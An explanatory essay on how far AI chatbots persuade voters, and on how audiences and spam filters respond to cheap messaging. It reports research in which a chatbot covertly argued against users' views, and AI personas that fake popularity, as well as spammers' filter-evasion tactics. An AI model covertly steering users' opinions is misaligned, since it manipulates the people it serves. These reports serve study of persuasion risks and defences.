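AI persuasion has smaller effects in elections that people already care about. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Three rounds of messages moved people 2 to 3 points out of 100 toward the AI's candidate, more than the average political advertisement does. The AI mostly moved people who had opposed its candidate, and it was more persuasive when it discussed policy than personality. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic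 drugs found shifts of 10 points or more, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

People who send persuasive messages usually want the recipient to do something rather than just agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

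The versions that changed the most opinions did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second study, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI got signatures mainly from people who already agreed but hadn't acted. A campaign seeking donations or turnout could therefore ignore its opponents and send its messages to its own supporters, who probably get the most messages from it already.

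The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers. In the experiment with human experts, it increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of these gains fade over months.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration policy, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | Five weeks | 57% |
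| UK political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Harris or Trump, described by Vargiu and Nai | One month | About a third |
| UK political issues, experts against AI, Hackenburg and colleagues | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Donations, experts against AI, Hackenburg and colleagues | About four and a half months | None detectable |

A campaign that needs its persuasive effect to last until election day has to talk to people late or more than once, during the same weeks that other campaigns want their time.

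### Getting people to talk

All of these political experiments paid people to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began quietly arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive chat.

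The open chat shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of quiet persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

Low exposure to the argument explains only part of the gap. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60%. But even people who came across the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open chat. Low exposure therefore halved the effect, and the weaker message cut it by another factor of five. The chatbot named the policy in a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

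A pushier assistant would have said more, but users noticed even this restrained version. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers chose basic income because people don't hold firm opinions on it and it fits into conversations about work and money, so a quiet campaign about an election would probably be less effective.

Opportunities were scarcer still in the 2026 midterms, when only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform were about the election. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for its assistant Claude in the last week of September. About 0.5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, and in one in ten thousand the user asked for a voting recommendation.

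Campaigns can instead seek people out. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that chatbots win votes more cheaply than advertising, even counting the cost of finding people. But the estimate assumes that a chatbot's full effect in a survey carries over outside it, while only 1% of an online video ad's effect does. That 1% was the lowest guess from a panel of 12 experts. At the median guess of 14%, the ad's cost would fall from $100 a vote to about $7.

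If both effects are discounted equally, the ad is about 50 times cheaper, since showing it to one person costs $0.05 and getting one person into a chat costs $2.64. Someone who chooses to chat probably pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's effect deserves a smaller discount. But to match the ad on cost, the chatbot would have to keep a share of its effect about 50 times as large as the share the ad keeps. The estimate of the ad's effect is also generous, because it comes from a three-minute video that had done well in earlier research, and most campaign ads last 30 or 60 seconds.

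Persuasion by chat is also limited by how few people take part. The researchers offered 8,253 Meta users $1 to chat, and 73 of the resulting conversations had at least two messages from the user, a rate of less than 1% of those who saw the offer. Extending the offer to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes.

Texting firms in the midterms report similar odds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a partner at Vector Political, a firm whose AI answers campaign texts, counted 2.5 million texts sent by July and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. The firm also reported a reply rate of 5% to 10%, which suggests that many replies went no further or that people got several texts each. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if someone answers.

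The cost estimates assume that each conversation has a lasting effect of five points on votes. At that rate, the texts would have gained about 1,250 votes from 25,000 conversations. The other 2.47 million texts led to no conversation, and deleting them at three seconds each would have taken about 2,000 hours.

Even so, a growing number of campaigns were using AI to text voters by late October, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI". The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, so a campaign may find them worth using even if they change few minds.

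### Is supply or reach the limit?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that supply never limited misinformation, because people could already find more of it than they wanted and a new falsehood has no effect unless someone sees it. Simon has since made a similar case about persuasive AI in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. He expects such AI to have little influence on election results in the near future, and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions.

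The experiments mostly support this position. An AI that shifts opinion by 10 points when people are paid to chat with it gets only about one person in a hundred to chat otherwise, and the quiet version had almost no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI beat the debaters, also accept that exposure may matter more than skill, because online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades each of them.

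Researchers who warn of coordinated AI personas reply that reach can now be faked. One operator can run thousands of accounts that post, remember earlier conversations and agree with one another, so an opinion that nobody holds can look popular. A ranking algorithm that counts replies and followers may then show it to real people. The same accounts can also spend months in a hobby group before they mention politics, which used to require many staff.

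A chatbot gains little persuasive power in a single conversation by pretending to be human. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a chatbot that claimed to be a person had the same effect as one that admitted to being an AI. Any advantage would have to come from scale or familiarity. Familiarity might help, since messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. But the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built was still not a strong persuader after four weeks of use, and people who trusted it changed their views only slightly more than people who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

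The effect of having many persuaders is harder to judge, because in each of these experiments one persuader talked to one person. None measured what happens when twenty apparent strangers agree, so the warning is still untested on that point.

Fake accounts can inflate follower counts, but they can't read a message or vote. Faked reach therefore matters most in places like social media, where rankings treat such signs of attention as evidence of what real people like. It doesn't help a campaign text, which reaches the phone anyway and then needs a reply. On social media, the effect of faked reach depends on whether the platform can keep fake accounts out. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks to tighten as AI improves.

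Opposing campaigns can use the same tools. In the Harris and Trump experiment, chatbots moved people toward whichever candidate the chatbots argued for, so two campaigns that reached the same voters equally often would largely cancel each other out. Voters would spend twice the time for roughly the same result. An advantage would then go to whoever reached more people, or to the companies that build the models, which can decide what positions their models will argue for.

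## How audiences learn to ignore, avoid and leave

In January 1759 the English essayist Samuel Johnson complained in *The Idler*, number 40, that newspapers carried so many advertisements that people read them carelessly (*The Works of Samuel Johnson, LL.D. in Nine Volumes, Volume 04*). Advertisers responded by promising more. Johnson mentions a ball of soap that also sharpened razors, and a necklace for teething babies whose seller told mothers they would never forgive themselves if a child died without one.

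Besides skimming, readers tire of a message after seeing it many times, which advertisers call wear-out. They learn to overlook whole formats, such as the banner across the top of a web page, even when a particular banner is new to them. They also use tools to block messages, or leave the channel. AI makes it much easier for senders to get around some of these responses than others.

### Tiring of one message

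People tolerate more repetition than one might expect. In *Advertising Repetition*, Schmidt and Eisend (2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that attitudes were most favorable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. According to Zuidgeest's summary of the paper, *Want to get your brand ‘on top of mind’?*, people get bored sooner when they care about the purchase, because they absorb the message in a few viewings. Ads for soap and breakfast food need many more. Spacing out exposures also improves attitudes.

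Those exposures took place in a laboratory, where people look at most of what the experimenter shows them. In the earlier numerical example, where sending was nearly free, the receiver read 12% of messages and the most profitable sender wanted to send twenty copies. On average, the receiver would read only 2.4 of those copies, and the sender would have to send about 83 for ten to be read. In a crowded channel, few people see any one message often enough to get sick of it, so wear-out gives them little protection.

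When people tire of an advertisement, they can also come to think less of the product. *Television commercial wearout* (Calder and Sternthal, 1980) found that repeating a pattern of commercials lowered viewers' opinions of both, and that techniques for holding viewers' attention did not prevent this.

A sender with an LLM can reword a message for every reader and every mailing, which should prevent boredom with the wording. People may still tire of the offer, as Calder and Sternthal's viewers did.

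### Too many messages at once

Researchers disputed for years whether clutter hurts advertisements. In a 1979 experiment, Webb found that people remembered fewer brand names when there were more commercials, but Brown and Rothschild found no such effect in 1993. Bonfrer, Danaher and Dhar (2004), in *The Effect of Competitive Advertising Interference on Sales for Packaged Goods*, point out that neither experiment included advertisements for competing brands. Studies that did include them mostly found that people remembered less.

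Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. In an Australian radio experiment, reported in *Recall of radio advertising in low and high advertising clutter formats* (Riebe and Dawes, 2006), listeners remembered the same number of advertisements whether they heard many or few, which could suggest that clutter did no harm. But listeners were more than twice as likely to remember each advertisement in the less crowded format, and almost three times as likely to recognize it when prompted.

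Viewers of real broadcasts also remember commercials less well when more of them compete in a break. Pieters and Bijmolt (1997), in *Consumer Memory for Television Advertising*, found a large effect in a database of 2,677 television commercials. Jeong, Kim and Zhao (2011), in *Competing for consumer memory in television advertising*, found the same pattern across four years of Super Bowl broadcasts. On Facebook, Nelson-Field, Riebe and Sharp (2013), in *More mutter about clutter*, found better recall when there were fewer advertisements, and small brands suffered more from clutter than large ones. They doubted that better recall would justify the price of a less crowded page.

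Recall is only a stand-in for what advertisers want. Bonfrer and colleagues looked at sales instead, using weekly data from Chicago in 1991 for seven laundry detergents and 18 breakfast cereals. They measured a brand's response to advertising as the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, and modeled it as

response = e^δ × e^(γ₁ + γ₂C) / (1 + e^(γ₁ + γ₂C))

Here *C* is the amount of advertising by competitors in the same week, e^δ is the response with no competitors on air, and γ₂ is negative if competitors' advertising reduces the brand's response. The fraction on the right is close to 1 when *C* is small, then drops steeply, then flattens out near zero. For example, if γ₁ is 4 and γ₂ is −1, raising *C* from 0 to 2 reduces the response by only about a tenth, but raising it to 6 reduces the response by nearly nine-tenths. This shape fitted the data better than a steady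 decay did, so a channel can absorb a good deal of extra advertising before it suddenly stops working.

The brands were advertising far more than was good for them. If they had all cut back, each would have got more from the advertising it kept. This is the common-pasture problem again, this time in real sales figures, but the figures cover only two kinds of groceries in one city.

### Learning where not to look

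The first commercial banner advertisements appeared on the website HotWired in October 1994. One, for the telephone company AT&T, cost $30,000 for three months. The founder of the agency that made it remembers that 44% of viewers clicked at first, according to Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, while MediaPost's *Happy 20th Birthday, Banner Ads. Now, Please, Retire* (2014) gives 78%. Either rate is higher than any advertiser sees now. People who clicked got a page of links to the world's great museums, at a time when interesting websites were hard to find.

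Click rates then fell for well over a decade. ClickZ's *Are Click-Through Rates Really Declining?* reports the averages for the early years, and Infolinks' *Beating Banner Blindness* (2014) reports a later average compiled by the advertising firm DG MediaMind. Infolinks was selling an alternative to banners, so it had a reason to emphasize their poor performance.

| Period | Share of views that led to a click | Where the figure comes from |
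|---|---|---|
| October 1994, one advertisement | 44% or 78% | Digiday; MediaPost |
| 1997, average | About 5% | ClickZ |
| Following years, average | 2%, then 1% | ClickZ |
| 2011 and 2012, average | 0.1% | Infolinks |

The 1994 figure comes from one banner, then a novelty, on a site full of curious people, so 1997 is a fairer starting point. Over the next 15 years, the average click rate fell by a factor of about 50. Not all of that drop came from people learning to ignore banners, because pages also carried more of them and people who went online later were less inclined to click on things for fun.

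Despite the collapse, American spending on online advertising grew by 31.5% between 2003 and 2004, to $9.6 billion, according to Poynter's *A Banner Decade*. Standard display advertisements break even at one sale in 50,000 views, the rate given earlier. If one view in a thousand leads to a click, 50,000 views bring 50 clicks, and only one of those 50 people has to buy.

Experiments showed that people who weren't clicking on banners had learned to overlook them. For Benway's *Banner blindness*, volunteers searched web pages for specific items and often missed the link they needed when it was in a banner, even though the designer had made the banner as conspicuous as possible. Animation didn't help, and people also often missed plain-text banners that looked nothing like advertisements. They missed banners at the top of the page, far from the other links, more often than those lower down. Giving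 one item in the list of links a brightly colored background did help people find it faster.

So the volunteers had learned which part of the page was useful and hardly looked at the rest. Drèze and Hussherr tracked people's eyes as they browsed and concluded that people avoided looking at banners. Banners still left some trace in memory, so a low click rate overstates how completely people ignored them. When advertisers moved to text, people overlooked those advertisements too. *Text Advertising Blindness* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people missed information in text advertisements on the right side of the page more often than in those at the top.

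Benway's volunteers were looking for information that was in the banner, but they missed it because they habitually ignored banners. This complicates the view that inattention is a sensible defense.

### Blocking, skipping and not picking up

People have avoided online advertisements almost since they first appeared. Prodigy, an early online service, ran banners along the bottom of the screen, and Digiday describes users covering them with a strip of plastic, which it calls the first ad blocker.

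Video recorders, and later digital ones, let television viewers skip advertisements, but this affected advertisers less than they had feared. *Do Digital Video Recorders Influence Sales?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Mela, 2010) found that getting a digital recorder had no detectable effect on what households bought.

Ad-blocking software did more harm, because it removes web advertisements everywhere without further effort from the user. PageFair, a company that helped publishers recover lost advertising, counted 615 million devices using it at the end of 2016. *The Effect of Ad Blocking on Website Traffic and Quality* (Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan, 2018) compared websites with different shares of visitors who blocked advertisements. Each additional percentage point of such visitors reduced a site's traffic by 0.67% over 35 months, and the affected sites published less as they lost revenue.

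Blocking also hurts the people who block. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior* (Todri, 2022) estimated that it reduces online spending by about 1.45%, with the loss falling on brands the shopper has never tried. Some of that money goes to familiar brands instead. This is a bigger problem for new companies than for established ones, because new companies rely on ads to introduce themselves. The Facebook experiment found the same thing about clutter.

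The simplest way to avoid a phone message is not to pick up. *Most Americans don't answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (McClain, 2020) reports that only 19% of American adults generally answered such calls, while another 67% let them ring but checked any voicemail. Checking voicemail is a reasonable way to screen callers when leaving a sensible message takes a person's time, but it works less well when a machine can leave one.

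### What happened to honest callers

Pollsters use the same telephone network as telemarketers and sound much like them for the first few seconds, and their response rates have fallen sharply as a result. *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (Kennedy and Hartig, 2019) reports that the response rate at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. At those rates, surveying 1,000 people meant trying about 2,800 households in 1997 and nearly 17,000 in 2018.

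Pew's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012) shows how the first part of the fall happened. Between 1997 and 2012, the share of households that interviewers could reach dropped from 90% to 62%, and the share of those households that gave an interview dropped from 43% to 14%. The fall in contacts alone would have cut the response rate from 36% to about 25%, while the rise in refusals alone would have cut it to about 12%. So people still answered the phone quite often, but more of them hung up when they heard a stranger with a script.

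Telemarketing doesn't fully explain the fall in response rates to phone surveys. Households also got caller ID, moved from landlines to mobile phones, and became less willing to take part in face-to-face surveys. Kennedy and Hartig do link the latest drop to the surge in automated sales calls and to phones that wrongly mark pollsters' numbers as spam.

Pew's polls of the remaining respondents still matched government statistics on many questions, but they overstated how many people volunteer in their communities. This may be because people willing to give twenty minutes to a stranger on the phone are also more willing to volunteer. Telemarketers made polling more expensive but did not pay the added cost.

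### Do people tire of AI content?

Many people say they dislike AI content. Birchall (2026), in *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop*, cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 53% of consumers distrusted AI-generated search results and summaries, and another by the consultancy Baringo, in which 70% were uncomfortable with AI-generated media. An executive at the advertising group Publicis told Birchall that many people, especially younger ones, now assume everything they see online is fake, and that their attention has become much more expensive. Publicis sells help with this problem. Surveys also can't show whether the same people read or buy less.

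Experiments on labels are a better test than the surveys, and their results differ. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the argument, some that a human policy expert had, and some got no label. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. In the chatbot experiments described earlier, warnings and disclosures didn't detectably reduce persuasion either.

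Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling it false, and was equally strong for true and untrue headlines. People assumed that an AI had done all the work on the labeled headlines without supervision.

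The two results may be compatible. A policy argument gives reasons that readers can judge without caring who wrote them, while a headline is a bare claim that readers can judge by little except its source. If so, labels will have the most effect on the shortest messages. But participants in both experiments were paid to read what they saw. In a real inbox, a label might matter most before the reader opens anything, which neither experiment tested.

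The best evidence on whether distrust spreads beyond content that looks suspect comes from a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (Campante et al., *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2025). Some readers took a survey that showed them how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Afterward they trusted all news less, including news from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. But their daily visits to its site initially rose by 2.5%, and five months later they were less likely to have canceled their subscriptions.

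This is good for a newspaper with a long-standing reputation. For an unknown writer, candidate or shop, it looks like a repeat of the pattern for ad blockers and clutter. The evidence comes from one experiment with the readers of one respected paper, most of whom were presumably already fond of it.

People can ignore AI-written messages as a format only if they can recognize them, and some can. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five heavy users of LLMs voted together on whether AI had written each of 300 articles. They got only one wrong, even though some of the AI text had been through software meant to disguise it. They had learned to do this by using LLMs, without any training, much as web users learned where banner ads appear.

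In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to pick out AI-written profiles of job seekers, hosts and people looking for dates, and the participants couldn't do it. They took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, so profiles from a model that used more of these seemed more human than profiles written by people. Models have changed a lot since then, and so has the public's experience of them.

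Style may also become a less reliable sign of AI writing over time. One technology executive told Birchall that people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it. AI detection software also often mistakes the work of Ivana Bartoletti, the privacy chief at the technology company Wipro, for machine-made text. Bartoletti is not a native English speaker and writes in short, structured sentences. Readers tired of AI style would presumably make the same mistake.

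There is even less evidence on whether people habituate to AI persuasion. The experiments described here and in the previous section almost all measured the effect of a first encounter. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that familiarity with an assistant does not protect people from its persuasion, but the assistant argued openly with them only once. To test for habituation, researchers would have to let AI try to persuade the same people every week, on different subjects and for different sponsors, and compare the effect of the tenth attempt with that of the first. They would also have to let people delete the message or close the chat, since that is how people dealt with banners and sales calls.

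People may be slower to learn to ignore AI persuasion than banners. Someone who clicks on a banner and finds nothing of interest learns immediately that it wasn't worth clicking. But people in the AI chats could hardly tell which claims were false, and a person who never discovers that a message was misleading has no reason to trust the next one less.

### A cheap defense that cannot read

Ignoring a format takes hardly any time per message, and people learn the habit faster when they get more messages. The habit also works fairly well when senders adapt. Rewording doesn't help a sender whose readers have stopped opening that kind of message, and when advertisers switch to a new format, audiences learn to ignore that one too after a while. Habituation does better on the first two tests for a defense than many defenses that cost money.

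People decide whether to ignore a message before they know what it says. Suppose a person gets ten letters a month from strangers, and checking each one takes ten seconds. One letter is worth five minutes of the reader's time and the rest are worthless. The average letter is worth 30 seconds, so it makes sense to check them all. Now suppose AI multiplies the number of worthless letters by ten. The average falls to about three seconds, so it makes sense to open none of them. The good letter goes unread, although it is as good as before and its sender has done nothing differently. Anderson and de Palma describe this as the good going out with the bad.

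AI also widens the range of messages people ignore. Banners were easy to ignore because they had their own place on the page and few people wanted them. An LLM can write what looks like a personal letter, a question from a student or a note from a neighbor. If people learn to ignore those too, they lose much more than they did by ignoring banners.

The habit is also hard to undo, because someone who stops opening letters from strangers won't notice if the letters improve. Pollsters had the same problem. Even if they had made their surveys shorter and more interesting, people who hung up after four seconds wouldn't have known.

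## Spam filters: what they detect, what they cost and how spammers answered

People who ignore every letter from a stranger miss the good ones. A spam filter can examine a message before deciding whether to block it, and does so far more cheaply than a person could. Mail providers run several filters in a row, starting with those that take the least computation.

When a computer tries to deliver an email, the receiving server sees that computer's network address, called an IP address, before any text arrives. If the address is on a blocklist of known spam sources, the server can refuse the connection. If the server accepts, a program called a content classifier scores the message, and the provider puts it in the inbox or the spam folder. The user then reads it, deletes it or reports it.

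### From 348 million addresses to 28 buyers

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how much spam survives this route by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They infected some of their own machines, which Storm then used as relays between its controllers and the hijacked computers that sent the spam. The relays replaced the links in some emails with links to the researchers' own harmless copies of the spammers' websites. People received the same spam they would have received anyway. Over 26 days, the emails advertising an online pharmacy fared as follows.

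| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.27% |

Three quarters of the emails never got onto a mail server, for reasons such as a dead address or a blocklist. The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so the researchers had to assume that people who got that far would have paid.

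Kanich and colleagues couldn't count how many emails reached inboxes, since that depends on each provider's filter and each user's settings, but they added their own test accounts to the Storm botnet's mailing lists. Gmail put about one pharmacy email in 14,600 in the inbox, Yahoo one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A filtering appliance from the security company Barracuda, on slightly loose settings, let through one in 760. The figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, and they warn against using them to rank the services.

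Spammers charged about $80 to send a million emails. Since one in 14,600 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox, each one that arrived cost the sender about $1.17, more than the $0.25 to $1 that a printed letter cost. Each one that got past the Barracuda appliance cost six cents. A good filter therefore made reaching an inbox as expensive as post for spammers, while email stayed nearly free for everyone else.

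If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy emails would have reached inboxes, and nearly half of the recipients would have had to click to produce 10,522 visits. Most visitors must have had weaker filters or looked in their spam folders. The researchers found many small mail domains (the part of an address after the @) that apparently had no effective filter.

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, and spammers who sold for someone else's pharmacy usually kept a commission of 40% to 50%. Paying a spammer to send 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about 20 times that commission. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the pharmacy's spam for themselves, at very little cost per email.

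Emails that tricked people worked far more often than emails that sold things. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards asking recipients to download a program that would add their computers to the botnet. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and one in 265,000 postcard emails got someone to run it. The pharmacy emails produced one order per 12.4 million sent.

### Counting words

The simplest content classifiers compare the words in a message with the words in mail that people have already sorted as spam or wanted. Suppose a provider's sorted mail gives these invented counts.

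| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| cheap | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Tuesday | 0.5% | 5% | 0.1 |

A Bayesian classifier starts with the odds that any email is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word it finds:

odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

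If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 1. If "cheap" is 5 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and "pills" 40 times as common, the odds that an email offering "cheap pills" is spam are 1 × 5 × 40, or 200 to 1, which is a probability of 99.5%. This overstates the certainty, because "cheap" and "pills" tend to appear in the same spam, so the second word adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. Programmers call the method "naive" for that reason, but it still separates most spam from most wanted mail.

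The provider also has to choose how sure it must be that an email is spam before filtering it, because losing a wanted email is worse than having to delete an unwanted one. If the provider considers one lost email as bad as 99 spam emails in the inbox, it should send an email to the spam folder only when the odds that it is spam exceed 99 to 1, so the "cheap pills" email, at 200 to 1, goes there.

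The spammer can write "pi11s" instead. The classifier has no record of that word, so the word gives no evidence, the odds drop to 5 to 1 and the email reaches the inbox. But once users have reported enough of these emails, the misspelling becomes better evidence than the real word, because people rarely write "pi11s" in wanted mail. The spammer can also keep the real word and add a line about a meeting on Tuesday, which cuts the odds to 200 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 to 1. This trick lasts longer, since a provider can't treat "Tuesday" as a sign of spam without blocking a lot of wanted mail.

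Filters also make more errors for some users than for others. A pharmacist gets plenty of wanted mail about pills, and a classifier trained on everybody's mail will hide some of it. The provider can keep separate counts for each user, but this works only if the user sorts enough mail to train the classifier.

### Judging the sender

Blocklists filter email by the address of the computer that sent it, whatever the message says. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's computers against a widely used blocklist, which held four to six million IP addresses at a time, collected from mail sent to spamtraps (email addresses set up only to catch spam). Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. About three quarters of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, typically 4.4 days before. The rest typically appeared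 within an hour and a half afterward.

The list helped only where mail servers used it or something like it. Many domains accepted as much mail from a computer after it was listed as before. The typical listed computer also dropped off the list and came back five times, mostly because of apparent maintenance errors.

Rao and Reiley, who had both worked at Yahoo, report that in 2011 the company refused 80% of incoming mail based on the sender's address alone, so it never had to store or analyze those messages. They estimate that the provider's cost of dealing with spam was about $0.10 per user per year. At the earlier figures of three seconds per deletion and $20 an hour, that spending breaks even if it spares each user six deletions a year.

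Yahoo also relied on users to report spam, though only 6% of them ever did. A report mostly benefits other people, since the person who makes it could just delete the message. Still, 6% can be enough for a large provider. A campaign sent to a million inboxes reaches about 60,000 people who might report it, while a company with 50 mailboxes has about three.

Spammers exploited user reports by opening accounts at the provider, sending spam to those accounts and marking it "not spam", so that the classifier would learn to let it through. Providers therefore also have to judge how reliable each account's reports are, for instance by giving less weight to new accounts or to accounts that always vote the same way.

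### How spammers answered

Spammers' crudest tactic against content filters was to misspell words. A more thorough one was to make every email different, so that providers couldn't block a campaign by recognizing its text. The Storm botnet sent each hijacked computer a template and lists of interchangeable subject lines, names and links, and the computer assembled a unique email for each address. Other spammers put the sales pitch in a picture, so the classifier had no words to count. When providers learned to compare pictures, spammers added random specks to make each one slightly different.

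Fraudsters now use QR codes in much the same way. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) reports that they place the codes in the email or an attached PDF. This hides the link and moves the victim from an office computer to a phone, which may have weaker protection.

Blocklists contain addresses that have already sent spam, so spammers began hijacking other people's computers, whose addresses weren't listed yet. When blocklists started adding those addresses within hours, spammers turned to hijacked email accounts. Mail from a stolen Gmail account comes from Google's own servers, which other providers can't block without losing all mail from Gmail. The spammer also benefits from the account's sender reputation, the record of past behavior attached to an address, domain, number, account or person.

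The same trick works with any trusted service that sends email on request. Kaspersky found spammers using OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team, which sent their text from a genuine OpenAI address. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes fraudsters who forged the domains of familiar business services. Some organizations had set their filters to accept email from those domains, so the filters accepted the forged emails too.

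Links are harder to disguise than words because they have to take the victim to a working site. Kanich and colleagues found that almost 30% of the visits that security companies' automated programs made to the pharmacy site came within 20 seconds of the email. Only 10% of human visitors came immediately, and another 10% took between a week and a month. A filter that identifies a bad link within a few hours can therefore still protect many people.

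Spammers respond by showing automated scanners something different from what people see. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) tested 11 filtering products for the magazine *Virus Bulletin* and found that phishing emails now tend to combine an ordinary-looking invoice or account notice, a plausible sender, and a link that becomes dangerous only after several redirects and browser checks. Each part looks harmless to a simple scanner.

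### Fewer and larger mail providers

Anyone can still run a mail server, but filters have made it harder to run one well. A large provider gets more spam reports, spots new campaigns sooner and spreads the cost of its engineers over hundreds of millions of users. A server with three users, for example, has only three people to report spam and no engineers to work on its filter. Other providers are also more likely to filter its outgoing mail, because it sends too little to build a reputation.

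Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail companies' combined share rose from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. Filtering gave people a practical reason to leave small providers, and each departure improved the large companies' filters. The large companies' free storage and good mobile apps surely contributed too.

Organizations with their own domains use a wider range of email providers. DMARCguard's *Email Provider Market Share 2026* found Microsoft's business service on 19.6% of about three million domains and Google's on 13.6%. The scan counted each domain once, regardless of how many mailboxes it had.

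Anyone can still send email, but a few companies now control what reaches most personal inboxes. They gained that position by filtering spam for their users, and new senders have to satisfy rules that the companies don't publish in full.

### Do better filters bring more spam?

Plice, Pavlov and Melville argue in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* (2009) that better filters attract more spammers. Door-to-door salespeople gave up when nobody was home, but spammers don't, because a filter blocks their competitors too. An email that gets through lands in an emptier inbox and earns more, so new spammers join until the extra profit is gone. Similarly, in the earlier model, more senders wrote once the receiver could discard half the mail at a glance.

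Suppose a reader looks at two spam emails a week, and each look is worth five cents to the sender on average. At the earlier price of $0.0001 per email, a spammer breaks even when an email has a 0.2% chance of a look. Spammers will therefore send this reader 1,000 emails a week, because two looks per 1,000 emails is 0.2%. If a filter lets only 1% through, ten emails arrive and the reader still looks at two. The reader has 990 fewer emails to deal with, but each email sent has the same 0.2% chance of a look, so sending 1,000 still breaks even.

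The total sent rises only if a filtered inbox also makes people give more attention to the spam that remains. If the reader now looks at four of the emails that arrive, sending 2,000 is profitable. The argument fails once the filter is good enough. If it lets through only 0.1%, each email has at most a 0.1% chance of being looked at, even if the reader looks at everything that arrives, and spamming that person is no longer profitable.

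By that reasoning, spam to Gmail accounts should already have stopped in 2008. But Storm's mailing lists had the same mix of domains in every campaign, and the most common target was Hotmail, which let nothing into the test accounts. Storm's owners had little reason to prune the list, because sending their own mail cost them almost nothing and they could still make money from people with poor filters.

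Spam's share of all email is the only measure with a long record. Rao and Reiley put that share at about 88% in 2010. Bisson (2018) and Kaspersky give figures for later years, which Kaspersky measured from its own customers' mail.

| Year | Spam's share of email | Spam emails per other email | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 88% | 7.3 | Rao and Reiley |
| 2016 | About 58% | 1.4 | Bisson |
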